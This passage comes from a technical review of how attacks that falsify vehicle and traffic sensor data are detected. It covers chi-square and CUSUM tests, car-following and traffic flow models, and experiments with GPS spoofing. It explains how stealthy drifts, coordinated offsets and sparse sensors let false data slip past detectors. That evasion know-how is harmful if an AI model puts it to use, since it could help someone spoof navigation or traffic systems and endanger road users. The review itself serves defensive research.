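| 4 (false) | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 (false) | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| 6 (false) | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| 7 (false) | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| 8 (false) | 4.2 | 6.0, alarm |

No score reaches 5.99, so the chi-square test misses the whole attack, while CUSUM catches it at the fifth false reading. On clean data with independent, normally distributed errors, CUSUM with these settings would also raise fewer false alarms, about one every 36 readings compared with one every 20 for the chi-square test at 5%.

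Wang objects that the two parameters are hard to set in practice. Murguia and Ruths proved that b should be larger than the number of measured quantities, here 2. Clean scores average 2, so with a smaller b the total would eventually reach any threshold without an attack. But if b is too large, the test misses real attacks. With b at 5, every false reading in the table would leave the total at zero. Developers then choose τ to give an acceptable false alarm rate, and this calculation relies on the same noise settings as the chi-square test.

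CUSUM can also work without a Kalman filter. *Resilient Supervisory Control of Autonomous Intersections in the Presence of Sensor Attacks* (2016) applies it to the positions of driverless vehicles at a junction. The detector calculates every position a vehicle could have reached since its last report and measures how far the new report lies outside that range. It subtracts a small constant from this distance and adds the result to a running total. The constant is chosen so that the total tends to fall in normal driving, which doesn't require an exact distribution for the noise. However, each range starts from the last report, which may be false, so false positions that drift in steps a real vehicle could take would add nothing to the total.

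### Checking against the vehicle ahead

A simple motion model may assume that a car keeps its current speed. If the car brakes hard, its true readings look false. A car-following model reduces this problem by predicting how the car should react to the vehicle ahead.

The most common choice in these studies is the Intelligent Driver Model. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used it to reproduce traffic jams recorded on German motorways. It gives a car's acceleration as

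acceleration = a·[1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

with the desired gap

s\* = s₀ + v·T + v·Δv / (2·√(a·b))

The parts have the following meanings:

- a is the maximum acceleration. A stationary car on an empty road accelerates at this rate.
- v is the car's speed and v₀ is the speed it would choose on an empty road. The term (v/v₀)^δ reduces the acceleration to zero as v approaches v₀, and the exponent δ controls how suddenly this happens.
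- s is the actual gap to the vehicle ahead. The term (s\*/s)² makes the car brake when this gap is too small.
- s₀ is the gap the car leaves in standing traffic, and T is the time gap it keeps while moving.
- Δv is the car's speed minus the speed of the vehicle ahead. When the car is closing in, the desired gap grows and the car brakes earlier.
- b is a comfortable rate of braking. It is unrelated to the allowance in CUSUM.

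Wang and colleagues set a to 1 metre per second squared, b to 1.5, δ to 4, v₀ to 33.75 metres per second, s₀ to 2 metres and T to 1 second. With these values, a car following another at a steady 20 metres per second keeps a gap of about 23.5 metres. If the vehicle ahead slows to 18, the desired gap rises from 22 to 38 metres, and the model predicts that the car will brake at about 1.8 metres per second squared. Its speed readings should therefore fall, and a reading that stays at 20 is suspicious. A model that assumes constant speed would wrongly flag the falling readings and accept the steady one.

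Wang and colleagues put the Intelligent Driver Model into the prediction step of a Kalman filter, which improved the chi-square test in every setting they tried. Their experiments were favourable to the method because they simulated the following car with the same model. They acknowledge that a mismatch between the model and a real car's behaviour may cause new difficulties.

Wang and colleagues studied one mismatch, caused by delay. A car reacts to what the vehicle ahead was doing a moment ago, so their model uses slightly old data and ignores any change of speed since. If the car has been braking at 2 metres per second squared for half a second, the old speed is 1 metre per second too high and the predicted position is too far forward. The residuals then no longer average zero, but the chi-square test still measures them from zero, so it is too strict on one side and too lenient on the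 other. Wang and colleagues replaced the test with a one-class support vector machine trained on normal residuals. A follow-up, *Anomaly Detection in Connected and Automated Vehicles using an Augmented State Formulation* (2020), instead has the filter estimate the bias from the delay as well, and returns to the chi-square test.

*TRACER* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the Intelligent Driver Model to calculate sensitivities instead of residuals. The three sensitivities measure how strongly the predicted acceleration responds to a small change in the gap, the car's speed or the relative speed. In attack-free driving, each sensitivity stays within a limited range. The detector raises an alarm when any sensitivity calculated from the measured data falls outside its range.

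The sensitivity to the gap, for example, is 2a·(s\*)²/s³. With the parameter values above, it is about 0.07 at 20 metres per second and a gap of 23.5 metres. If an attacker halves the measured gap, the sensitivity rises eightfold to about 0.6, which may well be outside the normal range. The ranges are fixed in advance, so false readings cannot shift them while the car is driving. But false data that stay inside all three ranges will pass, even if they are far from the truth. The ranges also depend on clean calibration data, much as a learned detector depends on clean training data.

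### How false data corrupt the prediction

The main weakness of the Kalman filter tests is that the filter updates its estimate with every reading that passes. An accepted false reading pulls the estimate towards the false position. The next prediction starts from this estimate, so the next false reading looks more normal.

The filter from the earlier example has a gain of 1/4 and a residual standard deviation of 2 metres. Suppose an attacker adds a constant 4 metres to every GPS reading along one axis. For simplicity, there is no noise and the inertial sensors are accurate.

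| Reading | Error of the prediction | Residual | Score q | Error after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 m | 4.00 m | 4.00 | 1.00 m |
| 2 | 1.00 m | 3.00 m | 2.25 | 1.75 m |
| 3 | 1.75 m | 2.25 m | 1.27 | 2.31 m |
| 4 | 2.31 m | 1.69 m | 0.71 | 2.73 m |
| 5 | 2.73 m | 1.27 m | 0.40 | 3.05 m |

The score steadily improves even as the position gets worse. A constant offset c leaves a residual of c·(1 − K)ⁿ after n accepted readings, which shrinks towards zero. CUSUM does not help, because with the settings above its total rises to 1 at the first reading, falls to 0.25 at the second and is back at zero by the third. The best chance of catching a constant offset is therefore at the start.

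A gradual drift avoids even this risk. Wang's simulations used a version of the FusionRipper attack in which the GPS error starts at about 1 metre and grows by 7% per reading. In the noise-free example filter, the GPS error reaches 3.9 metres at the 20th reading, but the residual is only about 0.85 metres and the score is 0.18. The residual does not cross the threshold until the 46th reading, when the estimated position is already wrong by more than 17 metres.

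Murguia and Ruths analysed the worst case, in which the attacker knows the filter, the detector and the true sensor readings. Such an attacker can cancel out the noise and hold the score just below the alarm level indefinitely. Against the chi-square test in the example, the attacker can keep the residual at almost 4.9 metres. The filter shifts its position estimate by a quarter of that at each reading, so the position error grows by about 1.2 metres per reading, without limit. Against CUSUM, the attacker has to keep the score at about 3 in the long run, so the error still grows, but by only about 0.9 metres per reading. An attacker who knows less cannot cancel the noise and would have to drift more slowly to have the same chance of avoiding an alarm.

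Filters that adjust their own noise settings may have another weakness. Wang and colleagues use such a filter, which estimates the normal amount of noise from recent readings. If an attacker gets a series of false readings with moderately large residuals accepted, the noise estimate can rise, and later false readings then score as less anomalous.

The damage can outlast the attack. Suppose the falsification stops when the estimated position is 10 metres off. The next GPS reading is true, but its residual is 10 metres and its score is 25, so the detector raises an alarm. What happens next depends on how the car treats suspect readings:

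- If it only issues a warning and still uses them, the error shrinks by a quarter each time. The detector raises three false alarms and then falls silent.
- If it discards them, it throws away the true readings that would correct the error. In the example, it would go on doing so for more than 50 seconds, until the prediction became so uncertain that a residual of 10 metres seemed normal.

Discarding suspect readings therefore protects a car from attacks that the detector catches early, but prolongs the harm from attacks it catches late. Wang found a similar effect in one simulated drive with a drifting GPS signal. The chi-square test kept reporting an attack for about 10 seconds after the attack had ended, and CUSUM did so for about 15 seconds.

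The vehicle ahead provides some protection against false GPS data because it gives the prediction a second reference point. If false data move a car's estimated position 5 metres too far forward, the calculated gap shrinks from 23.5 to 18.5 metres. The Intelligent Driver Model then predicts gentle braking, at about 0.5 metres per second squared, but the speed sensor does not record a matching slowdown. The difference between predicted and measured speed is small at first but grows as the position error increases.

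This works only if the data about the vehicle ahead have not been falsified, as Wang and colleagues assumed in their experiments. An attacker who falsifies the positions of both vehicles by the same amount leaves the gap between them unchanged, so the data no longer conflict. Wang and colleagues consider such a coordinated attack unlikely, because the attacker would have to know the exact motion model and how the detector adjusts its threshold. Shifting both positions equally takes less knowledge, but the attacker would still need access to both sources of data and would have to increase the shift slowly enough to pass the test on the car's own position.

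## How can a traffic flow model expose false reports?

If an attacker shifts the reported positions of two neighbouring cars by the same amount, a check on their motion may find nothing wrong. A traffic flow model describes vehicles collectively, as a stream, so a detector can compare phone reports with the number of vehicles that sensors counted entering the road. Most of the experiments in this section used live falsification, the others interfered with control commands or with the traffic itself, and none involved training-time poisoning.

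### Flow, density and speed

Flow is the number of vehicles that pass a point in an hour, and density is the number on one kilometre of road. Flow equals density times speed, so if each kilometre holds 18 vehicles travelling at 100 km/h, 1,800 pass each hour.

Drivers slow down when the road fills up, so density also determines speed, at least roughly. The flow-density curve, which engineers call the fundamental diagram, describes this relationship. A common version is a triangle:

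- flow = v·ρ, if the density ρ is at most ρc
- flow = w·(ρm − ρ), if ρ is higher

Here v is the speed on an open road, ρc is the critical density at which queues begin, and ρm is the density of stationary traffic. The speed w is how fast changes spread backwards through a queue. With invented values of 100 km/h for v, 20 km/h for w, and 20 and 120 vehicles per kilometre for the two densities, the curve gives:

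| Density (vehicles per km) | Speed (km/h) | Flow (vehicles per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 100 | 1,800 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 80 | 10 | 800 |
| 120 | 0 | 0 |

The Lighthill-Whitham-Richards (LWR) equation combines this curve with the rule that vehicles neither appear nor vanish:

∂ρ/∂t + ∂q(ρ)/∂x = 0

The first term is the rate at which density rises at a given place, and the second is the rate at which the flow q increases along the road. If more vehicles leave a stretch than enter it, the number of vehicles on it must fall by the difference.

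The equation also determines how fast changes travel. On an open road they move downstream with the vehicles. The speed of a queue's tail is the difference in flow between the queue and the approaching traffic, divided by the difference in density.

### A jam with too few vehicles

*Digital Eyes on the Road* (2026) describes an attack in which false phone reports make a navigation service show congestion on a clear road. Two counting stations can expose such an attack.

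Suppose a single-lane road is one kilometre long and has no side roads. Station A counts vehicles entering and station B counts vehicles leaving. At 8:00 the road holds 18 vehicles. Over the next six minutes A counts 182 and B counts 180, so 20 vehicles remain. Phones all along the road report a speed of 10 km/h during this time. On the curve above, that speed corresponds to 80 vehicles per kilometre, which is 60 more than the counts show. A queue moving at 10 km/h would also release only 800 vehicles an hour, but B is counting vehicles at a rate of 1,800 an hour.

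False vehicles take up no road space. *Securing Intelligent Transportation Systems Against Spoofing Attacks* (2021) makes the same assumption in a queueing model, where "phantom" demand does not affect the service of real traffic. To hide that a reported jam is false, an attacker would therefore have to falsify the vehicle counts too.

According to the LWR equation, if a real jam of this kind began halfway along the road, the flow at B would drop after 18 seconds, the time it takes to drive 500 metres at full speed. The tail of the queue would move towards A at 16 km/h and reach it in just under two minutes. If both stations still count 1,800 vehicles per hour after two minutes, the reported jam doesn't exist.

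Counting errors limit this test. If B misses 1% of vehicles, the calculated number on the road grows by 18 an hour. After about three hours and 20 minutes, the error is 60 vehicles, as large as the discrepancy the false phones caused. A detector therefore has to correct its running total regularly or rely on counts over short periods.

### Searching for a traffic state that fits

*Spoofing cyber attack detection in probe-based traffic monitoring systems* (Canepa, Bayen and Claudel, 2013) turns this kind of comparison into a general method for sensors of different types. The method checks whether any traffic state could have produced all the readings. *Networked Traffic State Estimation Involving Mixed Fixed-mobile Sensor Data Using Hamilton-Jacobi equations* (Canepa and Claudel, 2016) explains the underlying mathematics in more detail.

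The method gives each vehicle a number as it enters the road. The Moskowitz function M(t, x) is the number of the vehicle at place x at time t. At a fixed place, M rises at a rate equal to the flow. At a fixed time, it falls along the road at a rate equal to the density. The check then proceeds as follows:

1. Divide the road into stretches and the period into short intervals. The unknowns are the starting density of each stretch and the flow in and out during each interval.
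2. Turn each reading into limits on the unknowns. For example, if a loop counts 150 vehicles with an error of at most 4%, the true number lies between 144 and 156.
3. Add two unknowns for each phone track. One is the number of the vehicle carrying the phone, and the other is the rate at which M changes along the track as vehicles overtake.
4. Calculate what each piece of data implies for M elsewhere on the road. The value it implies at another sensor must never be lower than the value at that sensor.
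5. Add variables that can only be 0 or 1. Some of the formulas depend on whether a stretch is flowing freely or congested, and these variables record which.
6. Have a solver search for values that satisfy every condition. If there are none, raise an alarm.

Because the flow-density curve consists of straight lines, all the conditions are linear. The result is a mixed integer linear problem, a standard type with good solvers.

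The road from A to B illustrates the fourth step. Suppose a phone is reported to be in vehicle 100, which passes A at time zero. The phone reports a speed of 10 km/h and reports reaching the midpoint after 180 seconds. If no vehicle has overtaken it, only 100 vehicles have reached the midpoint by then, so at most 100 can have passed B 18 seconds later. But the real vehicle 100 passed B after 36 seconds, and by 198 seconds the station at B has counted 181 vehicles, so no traffic state fits both the phone's reports and the station's count.

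Overtaking weakens this conclusion. On a wider road, the phone could be in a slow lorry that 81 cars have overtaken. If the solver can use any overtaking rate, it may accept the report. Developers have to limit that rate or assume the phone moves with the surrounding traffic.

An alarm shows that the data conflict with each other or with the model, but not which source is false. Canepa and colleagues treat data from users as the insecure part. They also propose using the method offline to calculate the worst effect an attack could have, where the solver searches for the most harmful false data that still satisfy the conditions.

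They tried the method on a scenario in which an attacker falsified live reports from phones or vehicles. The scenario used real data from Mobile Century, a field experiment with GPS phones in California, and from Mobile Millennium, a traffic information system then operating in the north of the state. This test shows that the method can be applied to real traffic data, but one scenario cannot establish how many attacks the method would catch or how often it would raise a false alarm.

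Mobile Century also shows why a check that needs no identities is useful. According to Caltrans, California's transport department, the system encrypted identity information and handled it separately from traffic data, and no single organisation had access to both. This protects privacy but makes it harder to notice that many reports come from one person. A check based on the LWR equation can still run, because it needs only places, times and speeds.

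### Traffic observers

While the feasibility check tests a batch of readings, a traffic observer runs a model alongside the real road and corrects it continuously, much as a Kalman filter does for a single car. A reading at the end of the road corrects the estimates all along it, and designers choose in advance how strongly the estimate at each point responds. With suitable settings, the residual (the difference between the measured and estimated values) shrinks towards zero in normal traffic, even if the initial estimates were poor. A residual that stays large suggests an attack or a fault.

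*PDE Traffic Observer Validated on Freeway Data* (2019) describes an observer that estimates conditions inside a congested stretch of freeway from the flow and speed at its two ends. The researchers used recorded vehicle tracks to test its traffic estimates, not its ability to detect attacks.

That observer uses the Aw-Rascle-Zhang (ARZ) model. The LWR equation assumes that drivers immediately adopt the speed on the curve. The ARZ model adds a second equation, in which drivers respond to changes in speed ahead and approach the speed on the curve gradually. With a relaxation time of 60 seconds and steady traffic ahead, a driver would close about 63% of the gap between their speed and the speed on the curve within a minute. Researchers call ARZ a second-order model because it has two equations.

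Roy, Sattarzadeh and Dey (2021), in *Cyber-Attack Detection in Socio-Technical Transportation Systems*, prefer the ARZ model and criticise the feasibility method, arguing that a first-order model does not capture realistic driving and that dividing time into intervals adds errors. The first criticism is reasonable where speeds take time to adjust, as in stop-and-go traffic. The second is weaker because Canepa and Claudel solve the LWR equation exactly for the divided data. The only approximation is treating flow and density as constant within each interval or stretch.

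Observers can also help to locate false data. Biroon, Pisu and Abdollahi (2020), in *Real-time False Data Injection Attack Detection in Connected Vehicle Systems*, simulated a platoon of connected cars with cooperative cruise control, in which an attacker falsifies live data by inserting "ghost vehicles" into the communication network. The observer treats the platoon as a continuous stream and uses measured speeds and accelerations to detect the attack and find where in the platoon the ghosts entered.

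### A ramp meter in the wrong mode

A ramp meter is a traffic light on a slip road that limits how many vehicles join a motorway. *Detecting Switching Attacks On Traffic Flow Regulation For Changing Driving Patterns* (Ghosh and Roy, 2025) considers a system in which a central controller recognises rain, light traffic or heavy traffic and tells the meter which setting to use. An attacker interferes with that command.

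A single observer would work poorly in this system because rain changes the flow-density curve. An observer set for dry conditions would produce a large residual as soon as rain slowed drivers down, and the central controller may take 40 seconds to detect the change. Ghosh and Roy therefore run three observers in parallel, one for each setting. In normal operation, one of them should match road conditions at any time, so the detector uses the smallest residual and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold.

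During an attack, the observers still calculate with the inflow the central controller commanded, but the meter lets in a different number of vehicles, so none of their estimates should match the flow measured at the exit. This check works only if the detector has a true copy of the command and a true exit measurement. An attacker who falsified either could hide the mismatch.

Ghosh and Roy simulated a one-kilometre road with uncertain driving speeds, an inflow from the main road that varied by up to 10% and 2% noise at the exit sensor. They tested two attacks:

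- As rain set in, the attacker blocked the command to switch from the light setting to the rainy one. The ramp released too many vehicles. The residual crossed the threshold within 8 seconds.
- In heavy traffic, the attacker falsely switched the meter to the light setting. The ramp stopped releasing vehicles altogether. The residual crossed the threshold within 50 seconds.

Only the second attack is live falsification. The first withholds a true command without supplying a false one.

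The extra vehicles are unlikely to have caused the alarm after 8 seconds. In the ARZ model, no disturbance travels faster than the traffic. Even at 35 metres per second, the highest nominal open-road speed in the simulation, a change at the ramp would take 29 seconds to reach the exit. At the simulation's steady speeds of 6 to 8 metres per second, it would take more than two minutes. The detector may instead have reacted to the rain, which changed driving along the whole road at once. Neither simulation included rain without an attack, so it is unclear how well the three observers prevent false alarms when the weather changes.

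Ghosh and Roy also derived conditions under which, without noise, the total squared residual over time is at least a fixed fraction of the total squared attack, minus a constant. A sustained attack is therefore guaranteed to leave some trace in the residual, but it may not trigger an alarm, because a weak attack could keep the residual just below the threshold for a long time.

### Changes of speed that cancel out

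Some attacks leave no trace at a particular sensor. *Secure Traffic Networks in Smart Cities* (Roy and Dey, 2020) uses the ARZ model to derive mathematical conditions for stealthy attacks on a motorway with ramp metering. If an attack leaves every available measurement as it would have been without the attack, no detector that relies on those measurements can find it.

The simplified equations that Roy, Sattarzadeh and Dey use for small disturbances show how this can happen. In free-flowing traffic, a change of speed travels downstream as a wave. The attack's effect on the speed at the exit is

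(1/c) · ∫ δ(x, t − (L − x)/c) dx, from x = 0 to x = L

Here L is the length of the road, c is the speed of the wave, and δ is how much the attack speeds up or slows down traffic at each place and time. The integral adds up the attack's effects on the wave as it travels to the exit. If an attack slows traffic by 10 km/h in the first half of the road and speeds it up by 10 km/h in the second half, the total is zero. The exit sensor then records normal speeds even though drivers in the middle of the road have slowed down.

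In this model, the traffic actually changes speed, for example because an attacker has hijacked vehicles or spoofed their navigation. The detector checks for the effects of an attack on the road and does not examine the false data that may have caused them.

Roy and colleagues tested a detector with two observers. One used the exit sensor, and the other used positions from travellers' phones and social media posts. Either could raise an alarm. They began each simulated attack after 100 seconds:

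- When they disturbed the traffic in the middle of the road, the exit observer noticed nothing. The phone observer raised an alarm within 2.5 seconds.
- When they disturbed it near the exit, no vehicle in the affected area was sending data, so the phone observer noticed nothing. The exit observer raised an alarm within 1 second.
- When they disturbed a larger part of the road, both observers raised an alarm.

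A sensor therefore has to be in the right place at the right time. Phones make this more likely because they move with the traffic, but accepting an alarm from either observer also increases false alarms. If each gave a false alarm in 5% of checks, independently of the other, the combined rate would be almost 10%.

The phone observer also depends on an uncertain calculation. It uses a car-following model to estimate the gap ahead from a car's movement, then estimates density from that gap. A driver who slows down to read a sign could look like a driver in dense traffic.

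The phone data may be false too. Roy and colleagues trained a neural network on artificial posts to remove fake ones. In a test, it caught 98% of the fakes and classified 89% of all posts correctly. But it classifies posts by their text, so it can't detect false GPS coordinates.

### False jams that obey the model

A feasibility check misses any false data that fit at least one possible traffic state, and small changes to speed can be enough to do harm. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting*, Zhang (2026) attacked neural networks that forecast traffic from many road sensors. Using recorded data from three sets of Californian sensors, Zhang falsified the inputs of trained forecasters, which is live falsification. Zhang made the false readings agree with those of neighbouring sensors and change smoothly over time, like real congestion.

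In one case, Zhang lowered the readings of five neighbouring sensors, and of those next to them, from about 111 to 94 km/h. Without a defence, the forecast fell to 50 km/h, although the true speed was 110 km/h. If the flow is unchanged, the false readings imply a density only about 17% higher than the true one. On a one-kilometre road with 18 vehicles, that is three extra vehicles, which ordinary counting errors could hide.

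Zhang's defence detected the attack. It uses a learned model that compares each sensor's readings with those upstream and downstream and checks how smoothly they change. Here the false speeds were too low for their surroundings and changed too smoothly. With the detector, the forecast fell only to 97 km/h. Across the tests, the detector flagged between 62% and 100% of attacked readings and none in the slowest quarter of the clean data. The lack of false alarms in slow traffic is encouraging for ordinary queues, but crashes are rarer and more abrupt. Zhang acknowledges that the detector could mistake a real event with a similar pattern for an attack.

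Old readings can also look plausible when an attacker replays them. In *Secure Traffic Lights*, Oza, Foruhandeh and colleagues (2020) simulated a junction whose signal controller uses loop detectors to estimate queues. They replayed genuine earlier readings to the controller while it was running, which is another form of live falsification. The controller shortened the green phase and long queues built up, but an established model-based detection method missed the attack. The method used a simplified model of the junction, so the result does not prove that every flow model would fail.

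An attacker has more freedom where sensors are sparse. If A and B were five kilometres apart, a false jam at the midpoint could last 90 seconds instead of 18 before the flow at B contradicted it. The tail of the queue would take more than nine minutes to reach A.

Side roads without detectors make false reports harder to expose. Suppose an unmonitored slip road joins the motorway between the false jam and B. The reported jam would release 800 vehicles an hour and B counts 1,800, but the other 1,000 could have come from the slip road. The phone reports then fit B's count, and the only remaining evidence against them is that no queue reaches A. A detector on the slip road would rule out this explanation, unless the attacker could falsify its counts too.

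### True readings that break the model

A crash can make true data look impossible. Suppose a crash blocks most of the road between stations A and B. Station A still counts 1,800 vehicles an hour, but only 500 an hour get past the crash, and they drive through B at full speed. In the basic LWR model, vehicles that enter a clear road at A should reach B after 36 seconds. The model doesn't include the blockage, so no traffic state fits these readings, and the feasibility check raises a false alarm.

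During a crash, the number of vehicles between the stations grows by about 22 a minute, which an extra camera or a few phones in the queue could confirm. Conservation of vehicles still holds, but the same flow-density curve no longer applies everywhere. A detector that relies mainly on counts is therefore less likely to confuse a crash with an attack than one that relies on the curve, although it needs accurate counts and has to account for every entrance and exit.

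Lane closures change the curve by reducing the road's capacity, and rain changes it by lowering the open-road speed. In Ghosh and Roy's simulation, rain cut that speed from 30 to 25 metres per second, which adds almost 7 seconds to a one-kilometre drive on an empty road. Driving habits can change more slowly, for instance if more cars use cruise control and keep different gaps. A curve fitted to last year's traffic may then produce persistent residuals even when there is no attack.

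Developers can reduce false alarms by allowing larger errors or by adding a separate curve for each condition, as Ghosh and Roy did for rain. Both changes also make the detector accept more false data. If the model has a curve for rain, for example, an attacker can report rainy-day speeds on a dry day, and the detector needs a weather report to detect the false report.

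## Which approach did better when both faced the same attacks?

Few experiments have run learned and model-based detectors against the same attacks. The learned detectors usually scored higher, but they often had data that the model-based ones did not. This section covers only live falsification attacks.

### GPS spoofing on 68 trips

Wang compared the chi-square test, CUSUM and an isolation forest on two kinds of GPS spoofing. The routes came from 53 cars in a traffic simulation of downtown Seattle and from 15 real vehicles. Wang, Hong and Ban (2022) describe the same experiment in *Infrastructure-enabled GPS Spoofing Detection and Correction* and say the real vehicles were delivery trucks and passenger cars, with the cars driven in Albany, New York. Software generated the sensor readings for all 68 trips and then altered the GPS positions, so nobody spoofed a real GPS receiver, even for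 the 15 trips based on real driving.

Each attack began at a random moment and lasted between 5 and 35 seconds, with one GPS reading per second. The constant offset was 4 metres. The drift grew by 7% per reading, reaching 3.9 metres after 20 seconds and 10.7 metres after 35. A drift that ended within ten seconds stayed under 2 metres, so some of these attacks did little harm and were hard to tell from noise.

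The chi-square test and CUSUM used only the residual from the car's Kalman filter. The isolation forest received three numbers for each GPS reading, along with the same numbers for the two readings before it:

- the chi-square score
- the distance between the GPS position and a position calculated with the help of roadside units
- the uncertainty of that calculated position

The roadside units stood 1,500 metres apart and had a range of 500 metres. Within range, a car worked out its position from the radio signal. Between units, it started from the last position it had worked out this way and added the movement its inertial sensors measured. This calculation does not use GPS, so GPS spoofing cannot corrupt it. Wang assumes that the attacker cannot alter the roadside messages or the inertial sensors.

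Wang trained the forest on trips without spoofing. For the chi-square test and CUSUM, Wang tried settings close to those in earlier work and kept the ones that performed best in this experiment, so any bias from this choice would favour these two methods. The 2022 article adds two one-class support vector machines, one without roadside data and one with the same inputs as the forest.

Each cell in the table gives the result on simulated trips, then on real ones. Delay is the number of false readings before the first alarm. Position error is the root-mean-square error over the whole trip. The table omits the delay for the offset because it was zero for every detector.

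| Detector | Roadside data | Offset: F1 | Offset: position error (m) | Drift: F1 | Drift: delay | Drift: position error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square test | No | 0.56 / 0.54 | 5.74 / 2.52 | 0.47 / 0.44 | 3 / 6 | 5.69 / 2.02 |
| CUSUM | No | 0.69 / 0.66 | 4.53 / 1.90 | 0.21 / 0.22 | 14 / 16 | 4.58 / 1.19 |
| One-class support vector machine | No | 0.70 / 0.64 | 5.02 / 2.04 | 0.48 / 0.45 | 4 / 6 | 5.01 / 1.90 |
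| One-class support vector machine | Yes | 0.83 / 0.80 | 0.36 / 0.12 | 0.72 / 0.69 | 2 / 4 | 0.36 / 0.17 |
| Isolation forest | Yes | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.43 / 0.17 | 0.78 / 0.73 | 2 / 6 | 0.42 / 0.17 |

The isolation forest had the highest F1 against both attacks, on simulated and real trips alike. It did worst on real trips with a drift, where its recall fell to 67%, from 84% in simulation. Wang suspects that noisier positions on the real trips made the forest less sensitive.

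Better detection did not always mean a smaller position error. In the simulated drift, CUSUM caught only 22% of the false readings and the chi-square test caught 49%, yet CUSUM had the smaller position error. On simulated trips without roadside data, position errors were between 4.5 and 5.7 metres, which is more than the 4-metre offset. A car that accepted every false reading would probably have been about 4 metres off, and only during the attack. The extra error probably comes from discarding GPS data. After an alarm, whether right or wrong, the car relies on its inertial sensors, whose errors add up.

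With roadside data, the position error stayed below half a metre. This was partly due to better detection, but the car also reset its Kalman filter to the roadside position whenever it was in range of a roadside unit, and to the calculated position after an alarm between units. The detectors without roadside data had no such correction.

### Why CUSUM won on the offset and lost on the drift

The reported numbers suggest that CUSUM did poorly on the drift because it missed attacks. It missed 14 false readings before its first alarm, and an average attack had only 20. That leaves six readings to catch, or 30%, roughly in line with its recall of 22%. Wang instead attributes the poor result to extra false alarms, "especially at the beginning of the attack", but an alarm during an attack is correct.

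In simulation, CUSUM's precision and recall imply about 17 correct and 11 false alarms for an offset attack of 20 readings, compared with about 4 correct and 10 false alarms for a drift attack of the same length. These estimates are rough because Wang averaged the scores over many trips, but they suggest that false alarms barely changed while correct alarms fell by three quarters. CUSUM's precision on the drift is low, at 30%, mainly because it raised so few correct alarms.

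A formula from Murguia and Ruths helps explain the difference. For a position on a map, the average score of a reading is 2 plus the score it would have without noise. CUSUM can build up a total only while this average exceeds its allowance b.

The example filter from the section on vehicle motion models has a gain of 1/4, a residual standard deviation of 2 metres, an allowance of 3 and a CUSUM threshold of 5. If the car accepts every reading, a 4-metre offset produces average scores of 6.0, 4.3 and 3.3 for the first three false readings. CUSUM subtracts the allowance from each score and adds the results, which gives a total of about 4.5. Ordinary noise will often push that total over the threshold.

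In Wang's experiment, every detector reacted to the first offset reading, so the offset must have stood out more than in this example. Once the car discards a false reading, the filter's prediction stays close to the truth and the next false reading scores high again. Noise will still give some false readings a low score, and the chi-square test misses those. If developers don't reset CUSUM's total after an alarm, it can stay large enough to keep the alarm on through a low score. CUSUM is also less likely than the chi-square test to raise an alarm over a single noisy reading, which fits its higher precision on simulated trips, 60% compared with 52%.

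CUSUM accumulates almost nothing during the drift because the estimated position follows the false signal. In the example filter, the average score is only about 2.2 at the 20th false reading, which is below the allowance of 3, so the total tends to fall by 0.8 per reading. With the chi-square test, there is a small chance at every reading that noise and drift together will exceed the threshold. An early alarm is partly luck, but it keeps a false reading out of the filter and makes the next one easier to detect. The residuals in Wang's experiment were probably larger than in the example, since the chi-square test caught about half of the false readings.

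Murguia and Ruths expected a test with memory to do better against small, persistent attacks. They set both tests to the same false alarm rate and calculated the worst damage a fully informed attacker could do. Wang instead chose the settings based on performance, and the drift followed a fixed formula. A smaller allowance might have let CUSUM catch more of the drift, but with more false alarms.

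### Learning or roadside data?

The dissertation alone cannot show whether the isolation forest did better because it learned its rule or because it had roadside data, since every run of the forest used those data. The two support vector machines in the 2022 article come closest to filling this gap.

Adding roadside data to the support vector machine raised its F1 on simulated trips from 0.70 to 0.83 for the offset and from 0.48 to 0.72 for the drift. Gains on real trips were similar. Replacing the support vector machine with an isolation forest that used the same inputs raised F1 by only a further 0.03 and 0.06 in simulation, but from 0.80 to 0.93 on real trips with an offset. Wang, Hong and Ban also credit the roadside features rather than the learning method.

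Without roadside data, learning brought little improvement. The support vector machine did about as well as the better of the two tests on each attack, which was CUSUM for the offset and the chi-square test for the drift. Its one advantage was that developers would not have to guess in advance which attack to expect. It also raised many false alarms. On the simulated offset, its recall was 95% but its precision was 55%, meaning 45% of its alarms were false.

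Even this comparison does not test learning against physics, because both detectors combine the two. The support vector machine without roadside data follows the design of Wang, Masoud and Khojandi, which learns what normal Kalman filter residuals look like. The isolation forest uses a motion model twice, once for the chi-square score and once to calculate the car's position between roadside units. Adding roadside data also changed two things at once, by giving the detector new features and keeping the filter's estimate cleaner.

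The most useful missing run would apply a chi-square test or CUSUM to the difference between the GPS position and the roadside-based position. The forest's inputs already include this distance and a measure of its uncertainty, so the calculation would be easy. A drift could not reduce the difference by pulling the prediction along. At the 20th false reading, the difference would be the full 3.9 metres, compared with a residual of about 0.85 metres in the example filter. If the normal spread were again 2 metres, the average score would be 5.8, well above CUSUM's allowance of 3. A model-based detector with roadside data might therefore do much better than the results in the table.

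### How good the roadside data have to be

The benefit of roadside data depends on how often the car receives it. With units 1,000 metres apart, their ranges meet and a car on the road is always in contact. Wang measured an F1 of 0.92 on the offset and 0.83 on the drift, with a position error of 0.10 metres. At 2,000 metres, half the road is out of range. The F1 fell to 0.82 on the offset and 0.62 on the drift, still higher than any detector without roadside data achieved in simulation. But the delay in detecting the drift rose to six readings, twice that of the chi-square test.

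Wang also tried a spacing of 3,000 metres, but only on the real trips. F1 was 0.87 for the offset and 0.69 for the drift, compared with 0.93 and 0.73 at 1,500 metres on the same trips. Most of the simulated trips were shorter than 2,000 metres, so the experiment is weak evidence about long drives between roadside units. F1 tended to fall the longer a car went without roadside data, because errors from the inertial sensors accumulate. It was also slightly lower on highways than on local streets.

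The forest's results also depended on the accuracy of the roadside-based positions, about 95% of which were within half a metre of the truth in the main experiment. When Wang, Hong and Ban doubled the typical error, the forest's F1 on the offset fell from 0.86 to 0.71, mainly because more false alarms cut precision from 77% to 55%. That left it barely ahead of CUSUM, which reached 0.69 without any roadside data. On the drift, the forest's F1 fell only from 0.78 to 0.72, still far ahead of the detectors without roadside data.

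### The same filter, with and without the vehicle ahead

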